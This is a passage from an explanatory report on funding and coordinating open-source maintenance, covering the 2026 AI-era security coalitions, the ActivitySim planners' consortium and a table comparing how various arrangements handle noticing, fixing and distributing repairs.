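| Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance | FINOS, a finance industry group | June |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | NVIDIA | July |

They rightly aim to speed up repairs as well as cope with reports. Chainguard's security chief told Poireault that banks had used advanced AI models to find flaws they weren't equipped to fix. Lightwell is backed by $5 billion, over 200 times what the German agency had committed by late 2024 (treating euros and dollars as equal). But its stated purpose is to serve Red Hat's business customers, so everyone else benefits only if the repairs also go into the original software.

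Another large effort, Anthropic's Project Glasswing, started in April. The Linux Foundation (2026), a partner, described it as a $100 million project to find serious flaws and automate their repair. It is too early to know whether these projects shorten the time to a fix, and PHP's experience suggests that some delays will have little to do with money.

A shared body could at least remove duplicate work. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained in May that the project's private security mailing list had become almost unmanageable because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. In July the US government launched Gold Eagle, a programme that is supposed to include a central clearing house for such reports. Maintainers would still have to get each flaw repaired, so the clearing house should also help them find someone to do it.

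### Sharing the bill for a model

ActivitySim more closely resembles the shared models in hospitals and power grids. Transport planners use it to predict where, when and how people will travel if, for example, a city builds a new railway line. American regional planning agencies used to pay consultants to build and maintain separate programs that did much the same thing. In the 2010s several of them, including those for San Francisco, San Diego and Atlanta, began jointly funding one open-source program, ActivitySim.

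Members agree on a programme of work and hire developers to carry it out. If ten agencies each pay $35,000 a year, they can spend $350,000 on a program that none could maintain for $35,000. An eleventh agency can use the code for free, but it has no say in what the developers do next. Membership therefore buys influence over the work, which makes free riding less attractive, especially for an agency that urgently needs a particular repair.

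The consortium maintains the software, but each agency supplies its own data on residents, roads and jobs. If more people in Atlanta start working from home, the Atlanta model needs new survey data, however good the software is. The arrangement has lasted for years, and several large agencies have built their forecasting models on it. This is good evidence that agencies can fund software jointly despite competing local needs. It is not known whether members find errors sooner than agencies with their own programs.

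### How the arrangements compare

In this table, "yes" means the arrangement gives someone the task or pays for it, and "partly" means it helps. None of the arrangements has strong evidence, which would be a fair comparison with similar cases that lacked the arrangement. Moderate evidence is a measured improvement or a service that kept running with little interruption after its steward left.

| Arrangement | Notice | Report | Decide | Fix | Distribute | Adopt | Evidence |
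|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch registers | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Moderate: differences between two registers nearly halved |
| Time zone database | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Moderate: a new host within about a week |
| Debian | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Weak: clear rules, but no comparison of results |
| CRAN | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Weak: deadlines prompt repairs, but removal harms some users |
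| EPANET's users | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Weak: work resumed, but only after years |
| Sovereign Tech Agency and Alpha-Omega | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Weak: known spending, unknown effect on speed |
| 2026 coalitions | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | None yet |
| ActivitySim | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Weak: lasting cooperation, but no measure of faults |

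None of these arrangements fully covers the adoption of updates, which is a common difficulty. Eclipse Foundation's *Open source has won. Now comes the hard part* describes a 2026 survey in which 60% of organisations had trouble keeping their systems up to date and 20% had no defined process for handling security flaws. The foundation, which hosts open-source projects, presents foundations as part of the answer, but a foundation can't install updates on other organisations' servers.

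The Dutch government has more power over its own agencies, because the law already requires them to use the registers. In 2017 the Algemene Rekenkamer repeated its advice that the minister enforce this requirement. The minister had not committed to doing so, and the auditors again recorded "no action".
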